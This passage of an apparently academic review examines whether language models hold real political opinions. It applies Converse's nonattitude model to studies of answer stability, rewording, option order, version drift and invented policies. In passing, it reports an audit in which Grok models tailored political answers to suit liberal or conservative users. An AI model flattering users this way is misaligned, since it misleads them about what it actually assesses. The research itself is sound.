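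Base models seem to have learned a lot about which opinions go together, but their own answers show little of this constraint. In Tam (2026), *The Neutral Mask*, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", and called abortion access a right. The two continuations sound like committed partisans of different parties. The near-even survey answers of base Falcon and base Qwen are consistent with this pattern.

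The tuned version of the same model replied to political prompts with balanced summaries. Tam also compared the two versions' internal scores on 84 prompts, using a probe trained on the tuned version. The scores' standard deviation was .235 in the base version and .070 in the tuned one. This difference does not reliably measure lost partisanship, because the probe's scores have no established partisan meaning in the base model. But the steering experiments show that the tuned model kept a usable partisan direction, even though its ordinary replies rarely took a side.

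Tam suggests that the left lean in other studies may result from forcing models to choose. The free-text replies in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* support this only in part. Most were neutral, but the judges classed 30 percent of Mistral Large 3's replies as liberal and 6 percent as conservative. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 18 percent and 3 percent.

Graham and colleagues' experiments come closer to separating the two kinds of constraint. Besides fine-tuning GPT-4.1, they showed the original model five of the training answers in its prompt. On economics, this reproduced most of the effect of fine-tuning. On other subjects, the examples often moved answers in the same direction as fine-tuning but less far. The right-leaning examples had little effect on most of these subjects. The original model therefore already had some of the relevant associations, and fine-tuning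 made its own answers follow them more closely.

Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025), in *Adopting Beliefs or Superficial Mimicry?*, fine-tuned three models toward five ideological positions ranging from the progressive left to the conservative right. Naming the position in the prompt afterwards improved the match only slightly, so the models no longer needed an assigned role to express it. However, the training data covered 65 topics, so the models may have learned an opinion on each issue separately, without deriving one from another.

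### Training for even treatment

Developers can also train a model to treat opposing sides alike. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave models matching requests about opposed subjects, such as socialism and capitalism, or Obama and Reagan. GPT-5.5, for instance, wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to write an equally broad one of Islam. The researchers scored pairs of replies for even tone and individual replies for helpfulness.

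They then trained Qwen3-14B on roughly 500 prompts for each goal. On the prompts about tone, they multiplied a reply's reward for balance by its reward for helpfulness, so that the model could not earn a high reward by being evasive. The score for even tone rose from 20.9 to 61.5 percent, and the score for helpfulness rose from 51.6 to 95.1 percent. The best of the other models they tested, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47.4 percent for even tone and 87.6 percent for helpfulness.

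Even-handedness is a different property from constraint. A model that describes socialism and capitalism with equal care could still choose the liberal option on all 46 survey questions, or it could have no general outlook at all.

The training did, however, affect how much the model valued the lives of different people. Phan and colleagues estimated these valuations with the method from *Utility Engineering*, grouping people by race, religion, political orientation or public prominence. The valuations moved closer to equality in all four categories, which suggests that a general habit of treating groups alike can connect a model's answers without placing them on the left or the right. On the study's logarithmic scale, the distance from equality fell from 1.58 to .52 in one category, but only from 1.55 to 1.18 in another.

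## How stable model answers are when a question is repeated or reworded

Converse's interviewers returned to the same people after two years. Those people had lived through an election in the meantime, and some may have remembered their earlier answers. A language model that receives a question again in a fresh conversation has no memory of the first time, and nothing has happened to it since. If nobody alters the model, asking again after two years is no different from asking again after two minutes. (Chatbots that search the web are a partial exception.)

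Researchers therefore need a substitute for the second interview. They can use four kinds of change that add no argument or information about the issue.

| Change | What stays the same | Why the answer might change |
|---|---|---|
| Asking again | The model and the whole prompt | Chance in the choice of tokens |
| Rewording | The model and the meaning | Sensitivity to phrasing |
| Reordering or relabelling the options | The model, the question and the choices | Response bias |
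| Replacing the model with a newer version | The prompt and the model's name | A different model |

Repeating a question tests stability, while rewording or reordering it tests rewording consistency. Only testing a new version of the model resembles letting time pass, since the developer may have trained it on more recent text or rewarded different replies. The resemblance is limited, because a new version can also be an entirely different model under the same name.

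### Asking again in the same words

Many of these studies report agreement between two sets of answers as kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here *p_o* is the share of answers that match and *p_e* is the share that would match if the two sets were unrelated. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If a model supports half of all policies, unrelated sets of answers would match 50 percent of the time, and a kappa of .7 means 85 percent match. If it supports 80 percent of policies, unrelated sets would match 68 percent of the time, and the same kappa means about 90 percent match. Converse's respondents, who took the same side about 13 times in 20, would have a kappa of .3, though their answers were two years apart.

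*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* repeated identical prompts to 31 models at temperature zero and found a median kappa above .95. A few models were less consistent, such as Deepseek 3, which scored .71 on bills, so temperature zero does not guarantee identical answers in practice.

At temperature zero, even a kappa of 1 would not be evidence of an opinion, because the same prompt should produce the same answer whatever that answer depends on. A program that printed "support" whenever a question had an even number of letters would also give the same answer every time the question was repeated.

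Temperature zero also hides how close the scores of two answers are. Suppose "support" scores .1 higher than "oppose". At a temperature of 1, the model will answer "support" about 52 times in 100, but at zero it will do so every time. If a new wording lowers the score for "support" by .2, the figure at a temperature of 1 falls to about 48, a drop too small for most studies to detect, while at zero every answer switches to "oppose". The setting therefore makes a model look steadier when researchers repeat a question and more erratic when they reword it.

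A better test samples repeatedly at a higher temperature. *Beyond Prompt Brittleness* (Ceron, Falk and colleagues, 2024) collected 30 answers to each prompt, using 239 policy statements from voting-advice questionnaires in seven European countries. It counted an answer as settled only if the model clearly favoured one side, with a confidence interval that excluded both 45 and 55 percent. Llama 2 70B had a settled answer on over 80 percent of statements, and Mistral 7B on about 40 percent.

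Current chatbots are fairly stable in ordinary use. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, used the normal chat interfaces of Mistral, Gemini Flash, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus, the last at two effort settings. Each scored the long-term effects of 40 actions by recent US presidents on a scale from −5 to +5, twice a day for 30 days. Two runs on the same day differed by an average of .27 to .39 points for Claude and Gemini, and .55 for Mistral. The two runs gave an action opposite signs in less than 1 percent of cases for the Claude models and almost 4 percent for Gemini.

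### Rewording the question

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* also reworded the instruction before its survey questions. The original instruction was to pretend to be a US voter. Three variants kept this role but worded the instruction differently, for example with "imagine". A fourth did not ask the model to pretend, and a fifth asked it to answer "as an LLM". The table shows the agreement (kappa) between each model's answers to the reworded prompts and its original answers to 92 questions.

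| Model | Three voter rewordings, average | No pretence | "As an LLM" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | .96 | .88 | .82 |
| Grok 4 | .80 | .75 | .75 |
| GPT-5.4 | .80 | .57 | .55 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | .76 | .64 | .63 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | .69 | .49 | .31 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | .47 | .56 | .51 |
| Average of 33 models | .77 | .72 | .62 |

The average leaves out ten models that took a side on fewer than half the questions under at least one wording. Kappa here counts a refusal as a third answer, so part of the fall to .62 comes from models declining to answer rather than reversing a position.

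The study's description of the positions as "essentially invariant" to the verb in the instruction is too strong for individual answers. If half of a model's answers are "support", a kappa of .77 means about 11 of its 92 answers changed, even though the text of every policy stayed the same. Newer models are not always more consistent than older ones. GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-4o, and the 2026 release of Mistral Small scored .65 on the voter rewordings, compared with .82 for the 2024 release.

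An earlier comparison with people was more favourable to models. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, used GPT-4 to produce about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, including translations into four languages. They tested models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, and gave the controversial American questions to 165 people. Some answered several paraphrases of a question, and others answered different questions about the same topic. The large models were at least as consistent as the people.

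Models changed their answers less on uncontroversial subjects such as Thanksgiving than on controversial ones such as euthanasia. Among the controversial subjects, instruction-tuned models and people were both less consistent on euthanasia than on women's rights.

The comparison probably favours the models, because Moore and colleagues used the probabilities that a model gave to each option but had only one choice from each person. A model whose probability of support falls from 55 to 45 percent counts as almost perfectly consistent, whereas a person who changes sides counts as completely inconsistent.

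The same difference in method may explain why two studies disagree about base models. Moore and colleagues found base models more consistent than tuned models, while Ceron and colleagues got no reliable answers from them. Ceron's team needed a written answer that it could classify as for or against, and a base model may consistently prefer one option letter over another without ever writing a clear answer.

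A model that agrees with everything will also agree with every paraphrase, so paraphrasing cannot reveal this tendency. Ceron and colleagues also negated each statement. A respondent with a position should then switch from "agree" to "disagree", which makes kappa negative. On a sample of 50 statements, Llama 2 70B was about as consistent across paraphrases as six students, with a kappa of .89 compared with .90. On negated statements, kappa was −.69 for the students and −.36 for the model. If half of all answers are "agree", the students reversed their answers about 85 percent of the time and the model 68 percent. Six students are a very small comparison group, and the models are now old, but paraphrasing alone would not show whether newer models have the same problem.

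In Ceron and colleagues' tests, reliability generally rose with the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. *Whose Side Are You On?* showed models posts by politicians and asked for their view of each post in five ways, such as whether they agreed with it, supported it or favoured it. Agreement among the five wordings, however, rose steadily with size only for DeepSeek's models, from 23 percent at 1.5 billion parameters to 47 percent at 14 billion. Among the Gemma models, it was 64 percent at 4 billion parameters but 50 percent at 12 billion.

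The size comparison in *Whose Side Are You On?* included no model with more than 14 billion parameters, while Llama 2 70B has 70 billion, so greater size may help mainly above the range tested. The paper's five wordings were also not exact paraphrases, since one asked whether the post was compatible with the model's "usual response tendency" rather than whether the model supported it.

Many of the disagreements in that study involved neutral answers, which instruction tuning made more common. The tuned version of Gemma 3 12B answered "neutral" 22 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for its base version, and its answers to different wordings of a question agreed less often (50 percent compared with 61 percent). When neutral and unsure answers were excluded, agreement was about 68 percent for both versions. A tuned model can thus look less consistent because it switches between taking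 a side and giving a neutral answer, even if it doesn't contradict itself more often.

### Changing the order of the options

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* also shuffled the answer options. The next table compares kappa on the 2022 survey questions for identical prompts and after shuffling. The medians are calculated from the study's results for each model.

| Model | Identical prompts | Options shuffled |
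|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | .95 | .97 |
| Falcon 3 | 1.00 | .69 |
| Mistral Small | 1.00 | .60 |
| Mistral Nemo | .96 | .53 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | .88 | −.01 |
| Median of 31 models | .98 | .88 |

Mistral Small gave the same answers every time the questions were repeated, but changed many of them when the options were reordered. Llama 3.2 1B was also quite consistent when questions were repeated, but its answers agreed no better than chance after the options were shuffled. Repeating the questions without reordering the options would have made both models seem to hold firm positions.

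Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, found the same weakness on scales with more options. They gave 17 models established tests of sexism, racism and moral values, and changed one thing at a time. Most models were about as consistent when the items were rephrased as 150 Americans who answered both versions. Most models kept at least three quarters of their answers when a question mark replaced the colon after "Your answer". The models ran at their default temperatures, so some of these answers would have changed even if the prompt had stayed the same.

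Reversing the list of options made answers the least stable. Llama 3.1 8B kept 28 percent of its answers on the racism test, and Qwen 2.5 7B kept 19 percent on the sexism test. Random answers spread evenly over a five-point scale would match 20 percent of the time. In the human studies that Jung and colleagues cite, reversing a scale had little or no effect on people's answers.

A model that tends to pick the last option will pass a paraphrase test, because a paraphrase doesn't change the list of options. Reversing the list puts a different answer last, so the model's choice tends to change. This is probably why the same model can seem reliable on the first test and close to random on the second.

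### Stable averages and unstable answers

A model's overall political lean can stay much the same even when changes to the prompt reverse many of its individual answers. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, had models vote on thousands of motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments. For the Dutch and Norwegian motions, they also tested prompts that added detail, reversed the order of the labels, or replaced "for" and "against" with pairs such as "favorable" and "detrimental". Small models, including Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B, reversed a noticeable share of their votes, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini reversed very few. Yet the models' positions relative to the parties barely changed, and the models still voted most often with the left.

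The share of motions a model supports can stay steady even when many of its individual votes change. Suppose a model votes for 60 percent of the 2,701 Dutch motions, and a new wording reverses a random tenth of its votes. About 270 votes will change, but the share in favour will fall only to 58 percent, because most of the changes cancel out. A model that tossed a coin on every motion would have an even steadier average, close to 50 percent under every wording, although about half its votes would change each time.

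A stable average therefore doesn't show that a model has a stable position on any particular motion. But these models' votes must depend on the content of at least some motions, because they agree with some parties more than others, and coin tosses would agree equally with every party.

Vasilyev's results also show a steady overall pattern, though scores for some actions varied widely. All five chatbot configurations gave positive average scores to the actions of the Obama and Biden administrations and negative ones to those of both Trump administrations. On average, 94 percent of the scores for an action were within one point of its median. But on the expansion of parole and asylum admissions, 54 percent of scores were positive, 29 percent negative and 17 percent zero. Scores for the reshaping of the federal judiciary ranged from −5 to +5. These figures pool different chatbots, so some of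 the spread comes from differences between them.

### New versions under the same name

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave 1,506 opinion-poll questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Between the two versions of GPT-3.5, 27 percent of the answers changed. Only 2.8 percent changed when they ran the March version twice, and 7 percent when they ran the June version twice, so chance accounts for only a small part of the difference.

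GPT-4 gave an opinion on 97.6 percent of the questions in March and on 22.1 percent in June. In one example, the March version answered that the United States would become less important in the world, while the June version replied that the question was subjective and that it had no personal opinions.

Later audits followed models more closely. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season* (2025) covers 12 models and more than 12,000 questions over more than 100 days. According to Vasilyev, it found gradual drift and sudden jumps, and known updates explain only some of the jumps. Vasilyev also describes a 36-week audit by Nogueira and colleagues in which the political answers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude moved slightly to the right and became more hedged, often when a new version was released.

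In Vasilyev's own audit, answers from consecutive days differed by .08 to .20 points more than two answers from the same day, whose differences reflect chance. The most likely reason is that the presidential actions appeared in a new order each day but in the same order for both runs on a given day. The design cannot fully separate the effect of a new order from that of a new day, but a day's news should hardly affect a judgement about something a president did years ago.

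Over the next 24 days, the differences grew by only .06 to .14 points for every model except Mistral. Converse's panel also showed little sign of gradual change, and in both cases most of the instability was there from the start.

Mistral's scores changed mainly because the company replaced the system that produced them halfway through the month. The only obvious signs in the interface were a renamed option and, a day later, a missing one. Vasilyev's prompts stayed the same, but the average size of Mistral's scores fell from 3.2 to 2.5, and its confidence fell by about a point on a five-point scale. The new system was also more consistent between runs and closer to the other chatbots.

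Claude Opus 5 changed more briefly. On five days in the week before its successor came out, 8 percent of its scores at one effort setting and 14 percent at the other were zero, compared with no more than 2.5 percent on other days. It then returned to normal, and Vasilyev found no documented cause. On the six days when Claude Sonnet 5 reported a later cutoff for its training data, it wrote longer comments and rated proposed reforms as less contested, but its scores for presidential actions hardly changed. A researcher who asked the same question on one ordinary day and one unusual day could easily mistake a change of system for an unstable opinion.

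A model's behaviour, as well as its opinions, can change while its name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The paper also criticises earlier studies of drift, including the one on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, because none of them states the smallest change its method could detect.

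Researchers cannot always retest an old version of a model. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) ran the same scripted conversations on Grok 3 and Grok 4.3. Grok 4.3 no longer adjusted its answers to suit liberal users, but it still did so for conservative ones. Grok 3 is no longer available, so the comparison was possible only because the author had saved the earlier conversations.

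## Answers without an opinion behind them

When an answer changes although nothing relevant has happened, there may never have been an opinion behind it. Converse believed this of a large part of the American public. He tested the idea with his "black-and-white" model, which is simple enough to work through by hand and to apply to language models.

### The black-and-white model

In the model, nobody genuinely changes their mind. On any given issue, a share *p* of the public have a fixed opinion and always give the same answer. The rest have no opinion and answer at random, as if they tossed a coin at each interview.

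Take a yes-or-no question on which the public splits evenly, and code each yes as +1 and each no as −1. The average answer is 0 and the variance is 1, so the correlation between two interviews is the average, across people, of the first answer times the second. For someone with a fixed opinion, this product is always 1. For a coin-tosser it is 1 half the time and −1 half the time, which averages 0. Therefore

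correlation = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

Everyone with a fixed opinion gives the same answer twice, and so do half of the coin-tossers:

chance of the same answer twice = p + (1 − p)/2

If 13 people in 20 take the same side twice, as on Converse's typical issue, *p* is .3.

These formulas don't include the time between interviews, so the correlation should be the same over four years as over two, as it was in Converse's panel. If opinions instead drifted gradually, and answers two years apart correlated at .3, answers four years apart would correlate at only about .3 × .3, or .09.

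He also had a stricter test. According to the model, anyone who changed sides between 1956 and 1958 must be a coin-tosser, so their 1958 answers should not predict their 1960 answers at all. Those who kept the same side are a mixture of people with fixed opinions and lucky coin-tossers. Their answers in 1958 and 1960 should correlate at

p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p/(1 + p)

which is .46 when *p* is .3.

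Converse tried this first on the question about leaving electric power and housing to private business. It was the most ideological question and had the least stable answers, and little had happened between 1956 and 1960 that might have changed anyone's mind about it. He predicted correlations of .00 for the people who had changed sides and .47 for the others, and found .004 and .49. (His correlations distinguished strong from mild answers, so they do not follow exactly from the two-option formulas.)

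The other questions fitted less well. On some, the two correlations were closer to .07 and .35. Converse attributed this to a small third group who had really changed their minds. These people would keep their new answer in 1960, which would raise the correlation among those who had changed sides.

He used the same reasoning to estimate an "issue public" for each of eight issues, meaning the people who seemed to have an opinion on it. None included a clear majority of the electorate, and the one for power and housing included less than 20 percent. The groups overlapped only loosely, so someone who cared about race might ignore foreign aid. Among people who belonged to the issue publics for two issues, opinions on those issues correlated much more strongly, in a pattern closer to that of the congressional candidates than to that of the whole public. Some of this increase was inevitable, because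 selecting people with steady answers removes much of the random variation that weakens correlations. But the increase still suggests that missing opinions explain a good part of the public's low constraint.

### Why a good fit was not enough

A public with no coin-tossers can produce the same flat correlations and the same split between .00 and .47, so these results are weaker evidence for coin-tossing than they look. Suppose everyone has a steady leaning, with half the public saying yes 77.4 percent of the time and the other half saying no 77.4 percent of the time.

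| Prediction for an evenly split yes-or-no question | 30% fixed, 70% tossing coins | Everyone leaning |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between any two interviews | .30 | .30 |
| Same answer in two interviews | 65% | 65% |
| Correlation between second and third interviews, people who had changed sides | .00 | .00 |
| The same correlation, people who had not | .46 | .46 |
| Same answer in four interviews | 39% | 36% |

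The third row may be surprising, since these people do have leanings. But someone with a leaning is as likely to go from yes to no as from no to yes (.774 × .226 either way), so among people who changed sides, the second answer doesn't show which way they lean. Three interviews can't distinguish the two publics on an evenly split two-option question, but a fourth would separate them slightly.

Converse saw part of this problem. He conceded that some people might understand a question and be so torn that they were equally likely to answer either way. But he thought it absurd that one question could leave some people with no doubts and everybody else in "perfect and exquisite conflict", with nobody in between. He also expected that making the question easier or harder to agree with would push the torn people to one side, while people without an opinion would keep answering at random.

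The most direct early challenge came from Pierce and Rose (1974), in *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*. They rejected the claim that only 20 to 30 percent of Americans had true attitudes and that the rest declined to answer or answered at random. They argued that each interview samples from the answers a person might give, just as a survey samples from the population, so even people who have an attitude can be expected to vary somewhat in their answers. Using the same panel as Converse, they concluded that he had severely underestimated how many people had true attitudes.

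Pierce and Rose also pointed out that the answers were not distributed as evenly as coin tosses would be. According to Smith, Converse replied that the coin could be biased. A biased coin would explain the uneven answers, but it makes stability weaker evidence of an opinion. If people without an opinion say yes 70 percent of the time, they will give the same answer twice 58 percent of the time (.7² + .3²). Smith thought even a biased coin was too simple, because people without an opinion may also choose a middle option to be safe, say yes out of habit or follow cues in the wording. Some of these habits would produce the same answer every time.

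In *Comment*, his published reply, Converse (1974) also limited the model to the power and housing question. He wrote that people's true attitudes on the other issues might have changed, which the model does not allow. That leaves rather little support for a claim about the public in general, and *The Selectively Political Citizen?* reduced it further. Brooks (1994) reanalyzed the original answers instead of collapsing them into two or three categories. He found that the model's good fit was a product of invalid recoding, and that models that place people along a continuum fitted better. His results suggest, indirectly, that people without an opinion were not a majority on any issue.

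If the people who changed sides were answering at random, their answers should also have been unrelated to their positions on other issues. A reanalysis by Robert Erikson, which Smith describes, found associations averaging .29 among those who changed sides and .60 among those who did not. The first figure is about half the second, but guessing would have put it near zero. Smith's own figures for the power and housing question fit Converse's account better. Its associations with four other domestic issues averaged .45 in 1956 and .41 in 1958 among people who kept the same side, but only .09 and .13 among those who changed. Random answering is therefore a fair description of the unstable answers to that question, but a poor one for most of the others.

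Later work allowed for people who change their minds once and then keep the new opinion. In *Classification by Opinion-Changing Behavior*, Hill and Kriesi used four interviews with Swiss citizens, held between December 1993 and autumn 1995, about policies such as speed limits and a carbon tax on petrol. They also dropped the requirement that people with unstable answers agree and disagree equally often. Using the same data, Hill (2001) concludes in *An Extension and Test of Converse's "Black-and-White" Model of Response Stability* that the unstable answers look more like ambivalence than random responding.

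### The spread of a model's answers

The formulas also work for a single language model answering many questions, if *p* is the share of questions on which its answer is fixed. When the answers split evenly, the kappa between two sets of answers equals *p*. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, the median model had a kappa of .88 after the researchers shuffled the options. On this interpretation, it had fixed answers to about 88 percent of the questions and answered the rest at random, while Llama 3.2 1B, with a kappa of −.01, answered every question at random.

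But a mixture of fixed answers and coin tosses can produce the same kappa as a set of steady leanings, and Converse's correlations had the same limitation. With a model, a researcher can check which it is by asking each question a thousand times and looking at the spread. An even split among a thousand answers puts the true share within about 3 percentage points of 50%. A split close to 50–50 suggests a coin toss, and one close to 100–0 is a fixed answer. A steady 70–30 split is a leaning, which fits neither of the two groups into which Converse divided the public.

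A model that splits its answers 70–30 at a temperature of 1 will split them 84–16 at .5, while an exact 50–50 split stays the same at any temperature above zero. Whether an answer counts as a leaning or as fixed therefore depends partly on the temperature the researcher chose.

A 70–30 split in a model's answers can also reflect disagreement among the writers it learned from, rather than one respondent's mild preference. A base model may support a policy 70 percent of the time because 70 percent of the writers in its training text do, which could not explain the same split in a person's answers.

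An even split needs checking too, because response bias can produce one. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, by Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, provides the best-known evidence. They gave 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey and recorded the probability of each answer letter. Every model had a substantial bias towards the option labelled "A", and the smallest ones chose it almost regardless of the question. The bias remained when the researchers moved the letter A to other positions in the list, so it was partly due to the letter itself and not only to being listed first.

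To remove this bias, they averaged each model's answers over different orders of the options. In an example from their paper, a model is asked whether a person has given birth in the past year. It gives "A" a probability of .82 and "B" .11 when A means yes, and .80 and .15 when A means no. If we count only these two letters, the probability of yes is 88 percent in the first order and 16 percent in the second, for an average of 52 percent. That average makes the model look undecided, although it strongly favored one answer in each order. Researchers should therefore look at how the probability is spread across the answers in each order before they average.

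After the averaging, base models of every size gave nearly evenly spread answers to every question. The tuned models' answers varied more from question to question but were still closer to an even spread than to the answers of the American population. Even for GPT-4, only 6 of the 25 answers were closer to the census than to an even spread.

These results are weaker evidence about opinions than they may seem. The census questions ask about facts such as a person's sex, health insurance and employment. A model that has received no description of a person has no correct answer to give, so an even spread is reasonable. The study also measured evenness by entropy, which for a yes-or-no question is

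H = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

where *q* is the share of yes answers. Entropy is 1 for an even split and 0 for a fixed answer, but it is still .97 at 60–40 and .88 at 70–30. A model could have a mild leaning on every question and score close to 1 throughout.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues extended part of the analysis to opinion surveys. Earlier research had reported that base models' opinions were most like those of moderates, people on low incomes, and Protestants and Catholics. These groups' own answers were the most evenly spread across the options, so a model answering at random would resemble them too. Someone who answers by flipping a coin likewise looks like a well-measured moderate on a left–right scale.

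More recent models mostly do not answer at random on familiar issues. The Claude models in Vasilyev's audit, for example, almost never switched sides between two runs on the same day. Such answers are fixed in Converse's sense, at least as long as the wording of the question stays the same.

Converse could only predict how an easier or harder question would change an even split. A researcher can check this with a model by varying the proposed minimum wage, as in the test for centrist views. A model that splits evenly at $15 but takes clear sides at $10 and $25 has a position, while one that splits evenly at all three amounts has none that the question can detect.

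### Opinions on things that do not exist

The opposite problem, a fixed answer with no opinion behind it, is harder to see. Survey researchers look for these answers by asking about things they have made up. Nobody can have an opinion of a law that does not exist, so every answer for or against it is a nonattitude.

Smith reports that in 1980 George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about an invented law, and 33 percent took a side. *Pseudo-Opinions in Online Surveys* (Andersen, Mayerl and colleagues, 2023) lists other studies in which the share ranged from 10–15 percent to about 70 percent. The share depends heavily on the subject and on how easy it is to decline to answer. In an experiment that Bishop's group published in 1983, offering a "don't know" option reduced the share from around 30 percent to 10.

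In a 2019 online survey, Andersen and colleagues asked 1,288 adults in Germany whether their opinion of each of 14 organisations was mostly positive or mostly negative. Eight were real, such as Greenpeace and the United Nations, and six were invented. A randomly chosen half of the respondents saw a "don't know" option. The others could avoid giving an opinion only by skipping the question, and they were not told that they could skip it.

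| Invented organisation | Gave an opinion, no "don't know" option | Gave an opinion, "don't know" offered | Positive share of opinions, no "don't know" option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental Court | 86% | 63% | 80% |
| Coastal Aid Agency | 78% | 41% | 83% |
| German Nuclear Forum | 66% | 24% | 50% |
| Prague Energy Transition Initiative | 65% | 22% | 66% |
| World Space Agency | 59% | 21% | 66% |
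| Herbert-Schmaar-Foundation | 40% | 7% | 58% |

On average, offering "don't know" cut the share of invented opinions from 66 to 30 percent. The name mattered about as much. More than twice as many people had an opinion of the "Environmental Court" as of the "Herbert-Schmaar-Foundation", presumably because the second name gives them almost nothing to react to.

Survey researchers disagree about how people arrive at these answers. Some follow Converse and think people pick at random. Others think people work out what the name probably means and then answer sincerely. Smith gives the example of the Monetary Control Act, a real but obscure American law about bank regulation. Many people apparently thought it was a measure against inflation and supported it for that reason.

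Andersen and colleagues timed the answers to see which account was right. Quick answers were more likely to be opinions, which suggests that people were not puzzling over the names. But the effect was small, as respondents who took a second longer than usual over a question were only about one percentage point less likely to give an opinion. Since the answers also clearly depended on the names, people probably react to a name quickly and without much thought.

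Converse's test looks for stability and constraint, but both may come from a general attitude even when a person has no opinion on the particular matter. Someone who likes anything called "environmental" will approve of the fictitious Environmental Court every time an interviewer asks, so their answers can be stable. Their answers can also be constrained, because the same person will probably approve of real environmental bodies.

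Language models should be especially prone to such answers, since they are good at responding to what a name suggests. A test could follow the German design. The researcher would invent policies, check that nothing real has the same name, and mix them with real ones of varying obscurity. Some names should suggest a liberal measure, some a conservative one and some nothing at all. Half the prompts would offer the option "I don't know this policy". The researcher should ask each question in many fresh conversations, with the options in both orders.

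A model that says it does not recognise the policy is giving the only correct answer. If a model's answers split evenly between the options, whichever comes first, it is behaving like Converse's coin-tosser. If it nearly always supports the measures that sound liberal, it is applying a general political leaning to the policy's name, as German respondents did with the Environmental Court. If it supports every measure, or picks whichever option comes first, its answers show only response bias.

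A researcher could then ask the model what the policy does. Models sometimes give convincing, detailed descriptions of things that do not exist, and an invented description would show how the model had interpreted the name. A model might also reasonably assume that a law was passed after its training ended, so the question should date the law well before then.

The results would also help interpret answers about real policies. If a model is 95 percent consistent on real policies and 60 percent consistent on invented ones, its consistency depends on knowing something about the policy. If it is 95 percent consistent on both, a policy's name alone may be enough to produce consistent answers about real policies.

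### "As an AI, I don't have opinions"

Models often decline to take a side by saying they have no opinion. Taken literally, this means the model has a nonattitude. It could also be a refusal the model learned in training and gives regardless of how it would otherwise have answered. Or it could express a neutral position, like that of someone who has considered both sides and prefers neither.

People who say "don't know" are a similar mixture. Smith reports that in the 1956 interviews, about 61 percent of the responses that took no side were statements of no opinion, while 34 percent were "not sure, it depends". On power and housing in 1958, 23 percent of the undecided had been to college, compared with 4 percent of those without an opinion, and the undecided were nearly twice as likely to be very interested in politics. Smith adds that some people probably say "don't know" to avoid admitting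 an unpopular view, which is the nearest human equivalent of a model's trained refusal.

Between March and June 2023, GPT-4 became much less likely to give an opinion on poll questions. This is good evidence that training can make a model say it has no opinion. If that statement simply reported a lack of opinions, GPT-4 would have had to lose most of its opinions in three months. A change in how OpenAI trained it to respond is a much more natural explanation. The June version still may not have been holding opinions back, since training could also have changed the answers it would have given if it hadn't refused.

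Allowing only "support" or "oppose" as answers can help distinguish these readings of a refusal. A model with no attitude should split about evenly or follow the order of the options. If the refusal hides a leaning, the forced answers should stay consistent when the options are shuffled or the question is reworded. A neutral model would also split evenly, so identifying it requires a question with moderate options. It should choose those consistently and reject proposals from both sides that go too far.

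Forced answers are not necessarily truer, though. Röttger and colleagues found in 2024 that models answer differently when they are not forced to choose, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues in which multiple-choice answers did not reliably match what models wrote freely. The mostly neutral free replies in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* are consistent with this, although the questions differed from those in the forced survey. A forced answer shows what a model does when told to choose, and a person who uses the model without that instruction may never see the position.

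The usual way of reading a model's probabilities hides refusals. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, for example, kept only the probabilities of the answer letters and rescaled them to add up to 1. Suppose a model puts 2 percent on "A", 1 percent on "B" and 97 percent on words that begin a refusal. After rescaling, A has 67 percent and B has 33 percent, which looks like a preference for A. Researchers could easily report the discarded probability next to the result.

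Simulated citizens have even less opportunity to say that they have no opinion. Bang and colleagues told each persona to answer with a single number, which left no option for "don't know". Real surveys differ in how openly they offer that option. When American interviewers in 1978 asked people to place themselves between liberal and conservative, 4.7 percent said "don't know" if the question did not mention that possibility and 22.4 percent if it did. Converse's interviewers went further and told people at the outset that nobody was expected to have an opinion on everything. Roughly 30 to 35 percent of respondents then took no side on power and housing, depending on whether the undecided are included.

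Putting "don't know" back into the prompt would be a start, but the right personas should also choose it. In the human surveys, people with little education and little interest in politics were the most likely to say "don't know". If simulated citizens chose it equally often whatever their description, the overall rate could match a real survey while the wrong people gave opinions. The German results offer a stricter check. A realistic simulated public should give many more opinions about an Environmental Court than about a Herbert-Schmaar-Foundation, and the total number of opinions should fall by more than half when the question offers "don't know".

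## Achen's critique: unstable answers from stable opinions

Converse argued that people gave unstable answers because they had no opinion. In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, Achen (1975) reanalysed the same interviews from 1956 to 1960 and concluded that vague questions accounted for nearly all of the inconsistency.

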